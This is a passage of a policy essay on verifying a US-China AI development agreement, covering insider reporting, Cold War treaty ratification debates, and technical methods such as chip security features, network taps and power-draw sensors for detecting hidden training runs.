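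He also describes an experiment in which students supervised two workers who produced the same amount. The supervisors could watch one closely and the other hardly at all. Almost all of them later said the worker they had watched closely needed more supervision, presumably because they thought he might have worked only because he was being watched. Chinese officials could similarly attribute American compliance to fear of newspapers and give Washington no credit for good faith. An experiment on students is weak evidence about governments, though, and Beijing may not care why Washington complies as long as newspapers would still report violations.

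### Krass's comparison of the superpowers

Krass identified two differences between the United States and the Soviet Union that affected verification, one of which was how much information each made public. Soviet publications contained almost nothing useful about military matters, while Americans published budget documents, congressional hearings, trade journals and frequent leaks. Much of the American material was inaccurate or politically motivated, but together it gave Soviet intelligence a far better picture than American analysts could get from Soviet sources.

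The other difference was that a few Soviet leaders could decide among themselves whether the evidence of American compliance was good enough, while in Washington rival agencies, senators and the press all had a say on Soviet compliance.

Krass thought this political difference mattered much more than the gap in information. He believed people exaggerated how much Soviet secrecy hindered intelligence, and he quoted Colby's view that the United States had penetrated the screen around Soviet weapons and forces. That was a reasonable judgement about missiles, but American agencies were badly underestimating the germ weapons programme, as Pasechnik showed four years later. They were good at finding large objects outdoors and much worse at working out what happened in laboratories. An AI agreement would have to cover both data centres, which resemble missiles in this respect, and research, which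 resembles the germ programme.

Secrecy also hurt the Soviet side, whose leaders had to negotiate without knowing what they were protecting. Krass writes that in the early arms talks, Soviet diplomats knew little about the weapons under discussion, and their military colleagues were reluctant to tell them. According to Coe and Vaynman, the Politburo later concluded that the military resisted inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

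### Promises that a rival can believe

A promise is easier to believe if a breach would probably be discovered. An American government that signed an AI agreement could point to the journalists, courts and employees who would expose a secret project. If Beijing found this convincing, it would have less reason to start a secret project of its own as a precaution. The United States would then benefit from being easier to observe, even if it had learned nothing new about China.

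This kind of reassurance can require little intrusion. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s limited large warships without inspections, because spies and newspapers could follow the construction of a battleship. Britain's Admiralty expected to hear of any new battleship before long. But Britain refused inspections of its land and air forces, partly because inspectors would have seen how low its stocks of war material had fallen. The naval limits held back competition until the mid-1930s, when Germany and Japan abandoned them. Coe and Vaynman infer that open states should find it easier to make agreements with each other than with closed ones.

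When an open state deals with a closed one, the closed state gets most of the reassurance. American openness gives Washington no information about China. It also weakens Washington's bargaining position, because a rival that can read about American projects in the newspapers has less reason to offer access to its own in exchange. In the Cold War the United States pressed for inspections partly to make up for this imbalance, and the Soviet Union resisted. One former American negotiator said that Moscow treated every verification clause as a concession and expected something in return. The imbalance seems to be the strongest argument that openness is a disadvantage, and it would apply even if both sides intended to comply.

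Reassurance also does not help if the rival would race anyway. Chinese leaders who expected advanced AI to bring lasting dominance might pursue it even if they were confident that the United States was holding back.

### Catching violations by one's own companies

A government that signs an AI agreement answers for companies it doesn't run. If an American laboratory secretly exceeded a limit on computation, China would probably blame the American government, even if no official had known. If an employee reported the breach to an American regulator, the government could stop it and disclose it on its own terms before Chinese intelligence found it.

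Open states need this help more because their companies have more freedom to act without the government's knowledge. Open states also have courts and journalists who can pursue a complaint that an agency ignores. But China already rewards some corporate insiders for reporting, so it can gain as well. The gain is largest where private firms do the work and smallest in government projects, whether American or Chinese.

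### Whether a closed rival would believe in the openness

Chinese officials might well doubt that American insiders and newspapers would reveal a secret AI project. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed more than 100,000 people at its peak, and the American public learned of it only when the first bomb fell on Japan. The American government still keeps a great deal secret. National Intelligence University (2023) puts the cost of security classification at $8.65 billion in 2007 and $18.39 billion in 2017, the last year with an official figure.

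Citizens of democracies also do not always want to know what their governments do in secret. Helga Hernes once headed the committee that oversees Norway's secret services for its parliament. In a review of a book by the political scientist Michael Colaresi, she writes that most citizens and politicians accept secrecy in foreign policy, and that many would rather not be told about covert operations.

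In *A Boom with Review*, Colaresi (2012) argues that some democracies manage secrecy better than others because they have freedom of information laws that cover national security, strong legislative oversight and a free press. *Democracy, transparency, and secrecy in crisis* summarises his later work as arguing that these institutions let a government keep a secret now on the understanding that the public will learn of it later. Officials who expect eventual disclosure have a reason to behave. But disclosure in 20 years would do little to reassure Beijing about a training run that takes a few months. So although these institutions make a democracy trustworthy to its own citizens, they may be too slow to reassure a rival.

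Coe and Vaynman's model assumes that both sides know the chance of detection, so it does not address what happens when one side misjudges that chance. If detection depended on insiders, Beijing would have to guess how likely Americans are to talk, and its guess could be far too low. The model also assumes that monitoring never raises a false alarm, though Coe and Vaynman say a modest number would not change their results much.

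Distrust can also distort how a rival interprets the evidence. Krass recounts that in the late 1950s, Maxwell Taylor and John F. Kennedy took the lack of evidence for a large Soviet missile force as a sign that one was about to appear. A suspicious official in Beijing could take a lack of leaks from the United States as proof of good security, and assume that any leak was planted. Krass concludes that evidence of compliance builds confidence only if both sides start out somewhat willing to be reassured. Coe and Vaynman would put less weight on trust, since good enough monitoring makes it unnecessary in their model.

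Beijing can test how often American secrets reach the press. Its spies presumably know some of those secrets, and it can check how many are later published, and how quickly. If newspapers regularly print what the spies have already found, including things that embarrass the government, Beijing can reasonably treat the absence of reported violations as some evidence that Washington is complying. The test would be most informative about commercial laboratories and much less informative about a classified project, which is where Beijing would expect Washington to cheat.

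### If spies can already see most of it

Soviet agents were passing Manhattan Project secrets to Moscow while the American public knew nothing about the project. Some people take hope from this kind of history, reasoning that if the United States and China each spy on the other's AI projects well enough, both are already fairly visible and neither can easily get far ahead unnoticed. On this view, inspections and insider reports would also do less harm, because the rival would already have many of the secrets they might reveal.

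Coe and Vaynman's theory gives this some support. It predicts agreements without inspections whenever each side can see enough by its own means. Talks on freezing the superpowers' missile forces failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in 1972, and Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to spy satellites. AI is harder to monitor than missiles, though. According to Daley's summary, *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that monitoring is easiest when a weapon looks different from civilian equipment and is separate from civilian industry. A data centre is easy to see, but the same chips can support a shopping service or a forbidden training run.

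Espionage is unlikely to work equally well for both sides. Chinese intelligence can approach American engineers at conferences and read what they publish, while the CIA reportedly lost many of its Chinese sources after 2010. Spying would therefore also expose the United States more than China. Intelligence is also hard to use, because a government that publishes its proof of a violation may reveal to its rival how it got that proof.

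The most serious difficulty is that a spy who can watch a training run may also be able to steal the resulting model. An agreement meant to keep dangerous AI from spreading could hardly depend on security that weak. American companies also have their own strong reasons to prevent such thefts. If they succeeded, Beijing would see less of their work and might suspect that they had something new to hide.

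## Whether the United States would accept an unequal arrangement

The Senate could reject an AI agreement even if it would leave the United States better off than a race. Thirty-four senators can block a treaty, and they can do so simply because they doubt that China would comply. Americans have argued over similar doubts for decades in debates about missiles, nuclear tests, and chemical and biological weapons, and those debates provide some evidence about which inequalities they object to.

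### How an agreement gains approval

A president needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present to make a treaty. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026) explains that the Senate consents by passing a resolution, after which the president may ratify the treaty. If all 100 senators vote, a treaty needs 67 votes, so a party with 51 seats would need 16 votes from senators outside the party.

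Treaties have made up less than 7 per cent of American international agreements since about the Second World War, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)*. A president can instead ask both chambers to approve an agreement through ordinary legislation, which takes a simple majority in the House and usually 60 votes in the Senate to end debate.

Such an agreement binds the country under international law as a treaty does, but Brookings (2020) notes that presidents have generally used treaties for arms control. One exception is the 1972 freeze on American and Soviet missile launchers, which Congress approved by joint resolution. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (1996) concluded that Congress can authorise a president to change the country's obligations under an arms control treaty without a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

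A president can also act alone. Barack Obama made the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a political commitment, without seeking Senate consent, and Donald Trump withdrew from it in 2018. An AI deal made this way could take effect quickly, but the next president could end it as fast.

A president could not set up insider reporting without Congress, even by avoiding a treaty vote. The Congressional Research Service's *International Law and Agreements* points out that many international agreements need a statute before American courts can enforce them. Congress would also have to amend the laws on trade secrets and classified records. Both chambers would therefore have to vote on letting Americans inform on American projects to a body with Chinese members, which would be awkward for almost any legislator.

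### The report on verifiability

Since 1977, U.S. law has required the executive branch to tell Congress how well it could verify an arms control agreement. Under the U.S. Code's *Verification of compliance*, the secretary of state must assess how well each part of any concluded U.S. agreement can be verified. The chair or senior minority member of the Senate's foreign relations committee, or of its House counterpart, can demand a similar assessment of a proposal during negotiations.

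The law requires the secretary to assume that the other side could use every method of concealment that the agreement does not expressly prohibit. For an AI agreement, this would presumably include threatening engineers who might report violations. A clause forbidding such threats could therefore improve the formal assessment, although a secretary who expected China to ignore the clause could still say so.

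The law covers "arms control, nonproliferation, or disarmament" agreements, and a government might argue that a cap on commercial training runs is none of these. Senators would almost certainly demand the report anyway. In 1988, Jesse Helms, a North Carolina Republican and determined opponent of arms control, used the requirement to argue that the Senate should not finish its hearings on the INF Treaty, which banned intermediate-range missiles, until it had an adequate report.

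### From "adequate" to "effective"

American officials in the 1970s promised "adequate" verification. Harold Brown, Jimmy Carter's defence secretary, told senators in 1979 that this meant detecting any Soviet cheating large enough to pose a significant military risk, in time to respond. Dewey writes that the strategic arms agreements of that decade counted launchers because satellites could detect them, while counting warheads would have required inspections that Moscow refused.

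The Reagan administration promised "effective" verification instead. Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, defined the term in a December 1987 speech, preserved in the declassified CIA file *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988). His standard was almost the same as the one Brown had called "adequate". The practical change was that the administration insisted more on having inspectors at Soviet sites.

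Critics expected more from the new word. The consultant Joseph Douglass, in Reason's *Trust But Verify*, took it as a promise of "real verification" and accused the administration of breaking that promise. In 1992 James Baker, then secretary of state, raised the standard somewhat by adding that the United States should be able to detect patterns of marginal violations. In 1999 Congress deleted "adequately" from the verification law but did not replace it with "effectively" or anything else.

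Under either standard, officials have to judge whether the United States could detect its rival's violations in time. Neither standard requires the rival to be as exposed as the United States. An agreement could qualify even if American violations were detected within a week and Chinese ones within three months, as long as three months was soon enough.

Detection might not come soon enough for AI. Nitze admitted that the Soviets might hide some missiles, but said they could not test them, train crews or maintain bases without the United States noticing, so the hidden missiles would have little military value. A secretly trained AI model needs no launch crews or flight tests, and its owner can copy it in minutes. Daley points out that detecting a forbidden run after someone has trained and copied the model reveals the violation but gives no warning of it. An American official defending an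 AI agreement would therefore find it harder than Nitze did to argue that a little undetected cheating was harmless.

### The missile treaty of 1988

By the time the INF Treaty reached the Senate, Reagan had reported Soviet violations of earlier agreements six times in four years. The Senate still approved the treaty 93 to 5, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Approves Major Arms Treaty in Time for Opening of Moscow Summit* (1988).

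Opponents mainly argued that the United States could not catch the Soviets cheating. Moscow had declared 650 SS-20 missiles. According to a press report in the CIA file, the CIA and the State Department estimated 700, while the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated 1,000 to 1,200. Citing an unnamed official, the report also claimed that the Pentagon had pressed the agency's director to lower his number because it might endanger the treaty. Helms accused the Soviets of concealing between 165 and 300 missiles.

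Helms proposed delaying the INF Treaty until the president certified that the Soviet figures were accurate. Senators set his amendment aside by 81 votes to 13 (Voteview, *100th Congress > Senate > Vote 572*, 1988). None of the ten attempts to amend the text won more than 26 votes (Los Angeles Times, *Conservatives Rebuffed in Senate as Bid to Amend INF Treaty Text Fails*). Secretary of State George Shultz conceded that absolute verification did not exist. Even Caspar Weinberger, a former defence secretary who supported the treaty, expected the Soviets to cheat, and Helms replied that they would do it just to stay in practice.

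Fear of American exposure had already shaped the text by leading Washington to give up on inspections at any time and place. Nitze admitted that only such inspections could offer hope of a guarantee against hidden missiles. The administration had thus chosen to learn less about the Soviet Union to limit what the United States revealed. Companies had little to lose because Soviet inspectors could permanently monitor only one American plant, in Utah.

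The treaty was also unequal in a way that Americans liked, eliminating 1,836 Soviet missiles and 859 American ones. The White House later credited it with establishing the principle that the side with more should give up more. The United States might more readily accept being easier to observe than China if an AI agreement favoured it in some other way, though Beijing would presumably want something in return.

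The critics were partly right in the long run. The Obama administration began raising concerns about a Russian missile in 2013, and Russia repeatedly denied a violation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. The United States detected the missile even though the treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, but it could not make Russia give the missile up and withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

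### The chemical weapons treaty of 1997

On 24 April 1997 the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 votes to 26, only seven more than it needed. In 1994 James Woolsey, then director of the CIA, had told senators that he could not claim high confidence in detecting violations, especially small ones. Opponents also argued that the most likely users of poison gas, such as Iraq and North Korea, would not join.

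Helms's committee had sent the treaty to the floor with conditions that would probably have kept the United States out. The Senate removed one that required the president to certify that the treaty was effectively verifiable. A two-thirds majority was therefore willing to accept a treaty with admittedly imperfect verification.

Exposure and company secrets mattered much more than in 1988, because the convention opened thousands of private plants to foreign inspectors. Opponents warned of industrial espionage. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members would receive most of the inspectors, still supported the convention. The industry had helped design the inspection rules, and it expected to lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the United States stayed out. AI companies might weigh the matter differently. They have closer rivals in China than American chemical makers had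 in 1997, and they would not lose comparable exports if the United States rejected an agreement, unless the agreement's members agreed to restrict trade with outsiders.

Congress then protected American sites from some of the inspections it had approved. The Senate's resolution forbids sending samples collected in the United States abroad for analysis. A 1998 law lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. Critics have long complained that other countries can copy these exceptions. Congress could easily do the same with an AI agreement, accepting insider reports in principle and then excluding military projects, where a violation would matter most.

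Opponents did draw on an insider's disclosure in the debate, but as evidence against Russia. They pointed to the Novichok nerve agents, which Vil Mirzayanov had helped to expose five years earlier, as a sign that Moscow would evade the ban. His disclosure was the sort of report an inspectorate would want from a closed state, but in Washington it made a treaty harder to approve.

### The test ban of 1999

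The Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 13 October 1999 by 51 votes to 48, with one senator voting "present". That left the treaty 19 votes short of the two-thirds majority it needed. Polls that year found that roughly four in five Americans supported a ban. Public approval of an AI agreement would help its supporters, but it cannot replace votes in the Senate.

Opponents said that the United States could not reliably detect very small nuclear explosions. Days before the vote, the Washington Post reported that the CIA had concluded it could not monitor low-yield Russian tests precisely enough. There had also been a false alarm in August 1997, when American officials suspected a Russian test after a seismic event near the Arctic test site at Novaya Zemlya. The event turned out to have happened under the sea, some distance from the site, and the CIA later accepted that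 it was not a nuclear explosion.

Doubts about the American arsenal were at least as important. The treaty would have banned tests permanently, and several former defence secretaries doubted that the United States could keep its warheads reliable without them. Some critics combined the two points and predicted that the United States would observe the ban strictly while Russia carried out tiny tests. This argument about unequal restraint assumed that American officials would obey the law, not that American scientists would inform on them. Company secrets hardly came up, since private firms do not test nuclear weapons.

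Politics made the defeat worse. Republican leaders scheduled the vote at short notice, and 62 senators from both parties signed a letter asking to postpone it. Some who voted no would evidently have preferred not to vote.

The treaty's text limits the use of human sources. A government must base an inspection request on the treaty's monitoring network or on technical information from its own national means, so an informant's word alone would not be enough. China objected most openly to such sources. When it signed the treaty in 1996, it declared that it firmly opposed any country abusing its verification rights by using espionage or human intelligence against China's sovereignty. A clause protecting insiders who contact an AI inspectorate might therefore meet its first serious opposition from China, before it reached the US Senate.

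### The germ weapons protocol of 2001

On 25 July 2001, after six and a half years of negotiation, the American envoy Donald Mahley announced that the United States would not support a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention. The protocol would have added declarations and site visits to a treaty that had no means of checking compliance. *United States Rejects Protocol* (Rissanen, 2001) called the decision a double rejection because Washington also refused to negotiate further on the text. The talks collapsed (Whitehair and Brugger, *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*), and the Senate never voted on the protocol.

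The Washington File's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) contains the full speech, including all three objections. Mahley mainly objected that the protocol would not catch violators. Dangerous chemicals come from a limited number of recognisable plants, but almost any sizeable biological laboratory could make germ weapons. The United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands. The protocol would have required declarations from a small, almost random selection of these sites, and visits to a random selection of the declared sites. He said that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not have produced useful results.

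He also argued that the visits would expose the wrong countries. Most visits would take place in states unlikely to be making weapons, because those states had most of the laboratories. The United States had the largest declared programme of defence against germ weapons, so it had the most secrets at risk. Its visibility, he said, perhaps made it more sensitive than other states to unfounded accusations, which it could refute only by revealing more. This is probably the closest any of the four cases comes to the exposure asymmetry.

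His third objection was that inspectors could infer a company's production capacity or manufacturing methods from what they saw. Mahley said the United States could not accept these risks when it could find "no corresponding benefit" in impeding weapons programmes. If he had thought the visits would catch violators, he might have tolerated some loss of secrets, as the Senate did with chemical plants in 1997. In a separate set of case studies, Wasil and colleagues attribute the American refusal to concerns about proprietary information, but that explanation is too narrow because Mahley also weighed the benefit of the visits.

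An article from the Arms Control Association, an American group that supports such treaties, blamed the new administration's broader "demonstrated antipathy to arms treaties". That probably explains why Washington gave up on the talks altogether, but not the doubts about verification, which the Clinton administration had shared.

Two weeks before Mahley's speech, witnesses discussed insiders at a hearing published as the House Committee on Government Reform's *Biological Weapons Convention Protocols* (2002). Edward Lacey of the State Department testified that human sources were essential for detecting germ weapons, because the same equipment can serve lawful and unlawful purposes and detection therefore depends on knowing the intention. He added that such information was often very hard to get, and that an international organisation would not be able to collect it. James Leonard, who had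 negotiated the original convention, supported the protocol. He argued that no cheating government could be certain that "no defector would emerge", perhaps with samples, so even a weak protocol could discourage some governments from cheating.

Six weeks after the United States rejected the protocol, the New York Times described the secret American germ projects, relying partly on unnamed officials. The rejection kept foreign inspectors out of American laboratories but did not prevent the disclosure. A senator who opposed an AI agreement because Americans talk too freely would face the same problem, since rejecting it would not stop them from talking to newspapers.

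### Which objection decided the matter

| Agreement | Outcome | "We cannot catch them" | "We will be exposed" | "Our companies will lose secrets" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty, 1988 | Senate approved, 93–5 | Main objection, but few senators accepted it | Settled earlier by narrowing the inspections | Minor |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | Senate approved, 74–26 | Strong, but two-thirds accepted the risk | Strong, and Congress added exceptions | Strong, but the industry supported the treaty |
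| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, 1999 | Senate rejected, 48–51 | Decisive, together with doubts about the American arsenal | Minor | Almost absent |
| Biological Weapons Convention protocol, 2001 | Bush administration rejected | Decisive | Important because officials saw no benefit to offset it | Important for the same reason |

Doubts about catching the other side cheating were the main reason for both rejections. Senators had the same doubts about both treaties they approved, so such doubts alone are not enough to defeat a treaty. In 1988 senators believed that hidden missiles would be of little use. In 1997 a large majority apparently thought that an imperfect ban on chemical weapons was better than none, especially as the United States was already destroying its own stockpile and would give up little by joining.

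U.S. officials mostly negotiated over exposure. When they expected real benefits from inspections, they narrowed the access or wrote exceptions, and then went ahead. They treated exposure as a reason to refuse only in 2001, when they expected no benefit.

Unequal reporting by insiders was at most a very minor theme in these debates. That is weaker evidence than it seems, because none of the four agreements gave employees a formal channel to an inspector, so senators had no such clause to attack. If an AI agreement included one, opponents would have a new and easily understood target, and they could demand that the clause be removed without rejecting the rest of the agreement.

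### The argument over China in 2026

The current debate is mainly about catching Chinese violations. In September 2026, David Sacks said on Fox News that Beijing had already rejected a slowdown. He contrasted AI with the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War, saying, "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify". The Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) reported his remarks and Trump's claim that stronger regulation could let China overtake the United States.

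Sacks's comparison makes Cold War verification sound easier than it was. Helms and Douglass made a similar argument about mobile missiles, which the Soviets could hide under any roof, and the Senate overruled them. But Sacks is right that AI is harder to verify in one important way, because officials cannot tell from a building's appearance what its chips are computing.

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a National Institute for Public Policy paper, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make the fullest recent case that an agreement would burden the United States more than China. They argue that American courts and officials would enforce it at home, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies ignored it, so China would catch up while the United States held back. They also consider meaningful verification almost impossible, because computing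 time, trained models and engineering talent are hard to inspect or cap. They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section containing the verification claim, which they then edited.

Their argument does not depend on insiders, because in their account the rule of law makes the United States keep its promise even if no employee ever reports anything. In their first historical example, they write that other governments knew about Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the will to act, so better reporting would have helped little. Germany was still a democracy for much of that period, and its journalists exposed some of the secret rearmament. A court sent one of them, Carl von Ossietzky, to prison for it in 1931.

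The paper is less convincing about what to do instead. Dodge and Hochberg want strict controls on cloud access and on chips, including those already in circulation. To enforce these controls, American officials would have to find out who holds the chips and what they use them for, which is much of what a verifier would need to know. Dodge and Hochberg admit that current enforcement has gaps. Their policy has the advantage of not needing China's consent, but for the same reason it gives American inspectors no right to enter a Chinese data centre.

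People who think verification is feasible mostly make conditional claims. Daley argues that a large training run is fairly visible because it needs chips, power and coordination, and can leave evidence before the model is finished. He accepts that more efficient training could make a limit on computation obsolete, and that some models improve by using more computation after training. Baker and colleagues, whose RAND study lists the people likely to know of a violation, concluded that states could eventually combine six largely independent methods of verification, three of them based on people. They also said that much of the technology still had to be built or tested. So Sacks may well be right about what the United States could verify today, but he has not shown that it could never verify China's compliance.

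Others would start with smaller steps. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, told the Associated Press that a formal agreement might be nearly impossible but that the two presidents could start by acknowledging the risks. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, favoured working with China towards a speed limit on AI progress, which he expected to be very difficult, while keeping American restrictions on chip sales.

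Yuyuantantian, a Chinese account linked to state media, made serious talks conditional on the United States first showing that safety rules applied equally to American companies. American employees who can report violations would be quite useful for showing this. Chinese officials may only have been looking for a reason to delay, but an American negotiator could still ask for something in exchange, such as access to Chinese data centres.

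### How much doubt is tolerable

Officials cannot decide by measurement alone whether an agreement is verifiable enough. Daley gives the example of the early 1963 negotiations over a complete nuclear test ban, in which the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Inspections had a technical purpose, because seismologists could not always tell a small underground test from an earthquake, but each number was a political judgement about how much uncertainty to accept. Krass's SIPRI study traces the disagreement further back. Americans regarded promises to disarm without controls as empty, while the Soviets regarded inspection without disarmament as close to spying.

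The negotiators gave up on banning underground tests and banned all other nuclear tests, which each side could monitor from its own territory. The Senate approved that narrower treaty by 80 votes to 19.

Daley draws on a history of nuclear verification by the political scientist Nancy Gallagher, who found that technical evidence narrows the range of reasonable opinion but leaves political actors to decide how much of the remaining risk to tolerate. For example, setting off a nuclear explosion in a huge underground cavity does muffle it, but people disagreed about whether a country could use this to cheat on a test ban. Opponents of a ban assumed that the geology and construction would favour the cheat, and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as a reason to reject the ban. Supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig such a cavity in secret and what would happen to a country that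 got caught.

Secrecy makes such disputes harder to settle. *Politics of verification*, a Reagan-era article in World Policy Journal, criticised both the supporters who said cheating was virtually impossible and the opponents who produced long lists of violations. The public could not judge between them, because governments kept nearly all the relevant information secret.

Daley expects the same contest over AI, in which some objections expose real defects and others are "killer amendments masquerading as engineering requirements". He also describes how demands for access could escalate. A government that fears espionage restricts access, so the monitors remain uncertain. Domestic opponents then use that uncertainty to demand more access, which increases the fear of espionage. He suggests that both countries test monitoring methods together before their positions harden, and publish how often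 the methods fail. Scientists did this for the nuclear test ban, but it took two decades.

Estimates of insider reporting would be even easier to dispute than seismic ones. The earlier model gave each Chinese insider a 0.05 per cent yearly chance of making a useful report, so the chance of at least one report from 287 people was 13 per cent. An opponent could plausibly divide the individual chance by ten, which would lower the total to 1.4 per cent. A supporter could multiply it by ten and get 76 per cent. Geologists could test their estimates by setting off explosives in a cavity, but nobody can run a comparable test of whether Chinese insiders would defy the state. Because American law requires the secretary of state to assume the worst about concealment, the official report would probably start near the opponent's figure.

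An administration seeking Senate approval would therefore be unwise to rely on reports from Chinese insiders to make its case. It could treat any such reports as a bonus and defend the agreement on the basis of verification methods whose failure rates it had tested.

### An obstacle of its own, or a form of distrust?

The complaint that agreements restrain the United States more than its adversaries is much older than AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2023) lists it as a standard criticism of arms control. Unequal insider reporting could be a separate reason to object, or a new example of the old complaint.

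If Chinese engineers became as willing to talk as Americans, Dodge and Hochberg would probably still oppose an agreement, because they think that Beijing would ignore it and that the United States would lose its lead. Sacks's stated objection would disappear if devices and inspectors could reliably detect a forbidden training run within days, even if Chinese engineers stayed silent and American insiders were still far more likely to talk. In both arguments, the silence of Chinese insiders is one of several reasons China might get away with cheating, and probably not the main one.

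General distrust does not explain everything either. Few senators trusted Moscow in 1988, yet 93 of them voted for a treaty with it. It helped that Reagan was the president asking for their votes, because nobody could easily accuse him of being soft on the Soviets. Clinton did not have that advantage in 1999. A president known for hostility to China could probably win approval for a less equal AI agreement than a president whose opponents already suspected him of weakness.

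The loss of lawful secrets is the part of the asymmetry that would remain even if verification worked well. Past administrations and Congresses dealt with similar fears by limiting what inspectors could see and take away. They never had to decide what an employee could tell a foreign inspector. Senators who would otherwise support an agreement might well insist that employees report to an American agency first.

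## How far technical verification can make up for silent insiders

If Chinese engineers are unlikely to report a violation, verifiers need another way to detect it. Baker and colleagues describe three technical ways to check what AI chips are doing: security features built into the chips, taps on the cables between them, and sensors that measure them from outside. A verifier could also track chips after they leave the factory and use satellites to look for hidden buildings. Researchers made real progress on some of these methods in 2026, mostly in tests on a single chip. Nobody has shown that any of them works against a government that controls the building, the staff and possibly the chip factory.

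### Security features inside the chips

An AI chip could keep a reliable record of the jobs it runs. This depends on secure boot, which lets a chip start only with basic software approved by an agreed party. If that software logs every job, the chip can sign a certificate linking a finished model to the code and data that produced it, using a secret key that the chip's owner cannot read. The chip would also keep a running count of the certificates it had issued, which the verifier would compare with the number received to check whether the owner had deleted any.

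A related feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties run an agreed program on data they keep hidden from each other. A verifier could use it to test a model without being able to copy the model. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software.

This approach could give the most complete view of what chips compute, but current chips are poorly secured. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who broke a certified Intel security module with a laptop. By Intel's count, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions of these technologies in 2024. Engineers usually cannot repair a flaw in the silicon, and replacing four million leading chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

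Under an agreement between the United States and China, each side would also have to worry about chips that the other had designed or made. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, cite a 2026 survey of ways to check a chip's design and manufacture, which found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, add that the tamper-resistant monitoring software a verifier would need does not yet exist.

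Chips could also be designed to run at full speed only with a fresh licence from the verifier, which would make a hidden data centre nearly useless. This would require preventing owners from physically altering the chips, which is a major unsolved problem. Licensing would also give a foreign or international body the power to restrict a country's computing, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any use of that power.

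### Taps on the network

The chips training a large model exchange data constantly. A network tap copies some of that traffic so that the verifier can check whether it fits the declared work.

A tap would reveal the most between individual chips. Those links carry around a terabyte of data a second and are often proprietary or packaged with the chip, so adding taps would mean redesigning cutting-edge hardware. Links between servers are slower and more standardised, but tapping them would reveal less. Even there, a single tap could fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds, so the verifier would have to work from random samples. Baker and colleagues say it is an unsolved problem to show from those samples that the cluster ran only the declared code.

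Cankaya and colleagues avoid some of this by placing the tap where the data centre connects to the outside world. Their device records a short digital fingerprint of everything that enters or leaves. The owner keeps the data, and the verifier can later demand a random sample of it to be checked in a secure facility. If the owner has changed anything in the sample, the fingerprint won't match. The owner can see everything the device sends to the verifier, so neither side has to trust a processor made by the other.

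If one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record. This is the formula used earlier for insiders, with records in place of people, but here the inspectors choose the sample and nobody has to volunteer.

The device was still a design in June 2026. Cankaya and colleagues expected a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The device would make it hard to send the results of a secret training run out through the tapped cables, but it would not prevent the run itself. It also relies on physical monitoring of the site, since someone could otherwise get the results out another way.

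A cruder option is to slow the connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow links could carry a model's answers to users but not the much larger updates that groups must exchange to train a model together. They thought this would need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the owner's code.

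### Power sensors and re-running the work

Electricity use can help show what kind of work a chip is doing and how much. The results from 2026 are much better for identifying the kind of work than for measuring the amount.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a sensor around the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of the chip training models, running finished models and doing other work. Their software told the three apart with 97 per cent accuracy. They then tried four ways to disguise training, which slowed the training by 28 to 69 per cent. They tested the software on each disguise after showing it examples of the other three. It caught at least 99 per cent of the training under three of the disguises and 48 to 88 per cent under the fourth. Adding an extra rule raised the result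 for the fourth to at least 98 per cent.

A real violator might use a disguise nobody has anticipated, so the detector in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) learns only what permitted work looks like and flags anything else. In a test on an H200 GPU, it detected all 188 periods of training hidden among permitted work, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The test used a very small model. The paper did not test an operator who adjusted the disguise to beat the detector, or whether the method can tell a permitted training run from a forbidden one, which matters if an agreement allows some training.

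At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, a data centre with 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. That rate is very uncertain because it rests on a single alarm. A verifier could presumably ignore isolated alarms and look for thousands of chips that depart from their normal pattern together, but someone still has to test this method on a whole data centre.

Power is a much weaker guide to how much work a chip has done, because the energy needed for one calculation varies. Kimpson and colleagues work out the largest amount of hidden computation, H, that a perfect power meter could miss:

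H = [(a − b)C + E] / c

C is the number of declared calculations, a and b are the most and least energy each could plausibly use, and E is the uncertainty about cooling, idle power and other overheads. The top line is the energy the owner could use secretly while the total remained consistent with the declared work. Dividing it by c, the least energy a hidden calculation could need, gives the maximum number of hidden calculations. These must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free.

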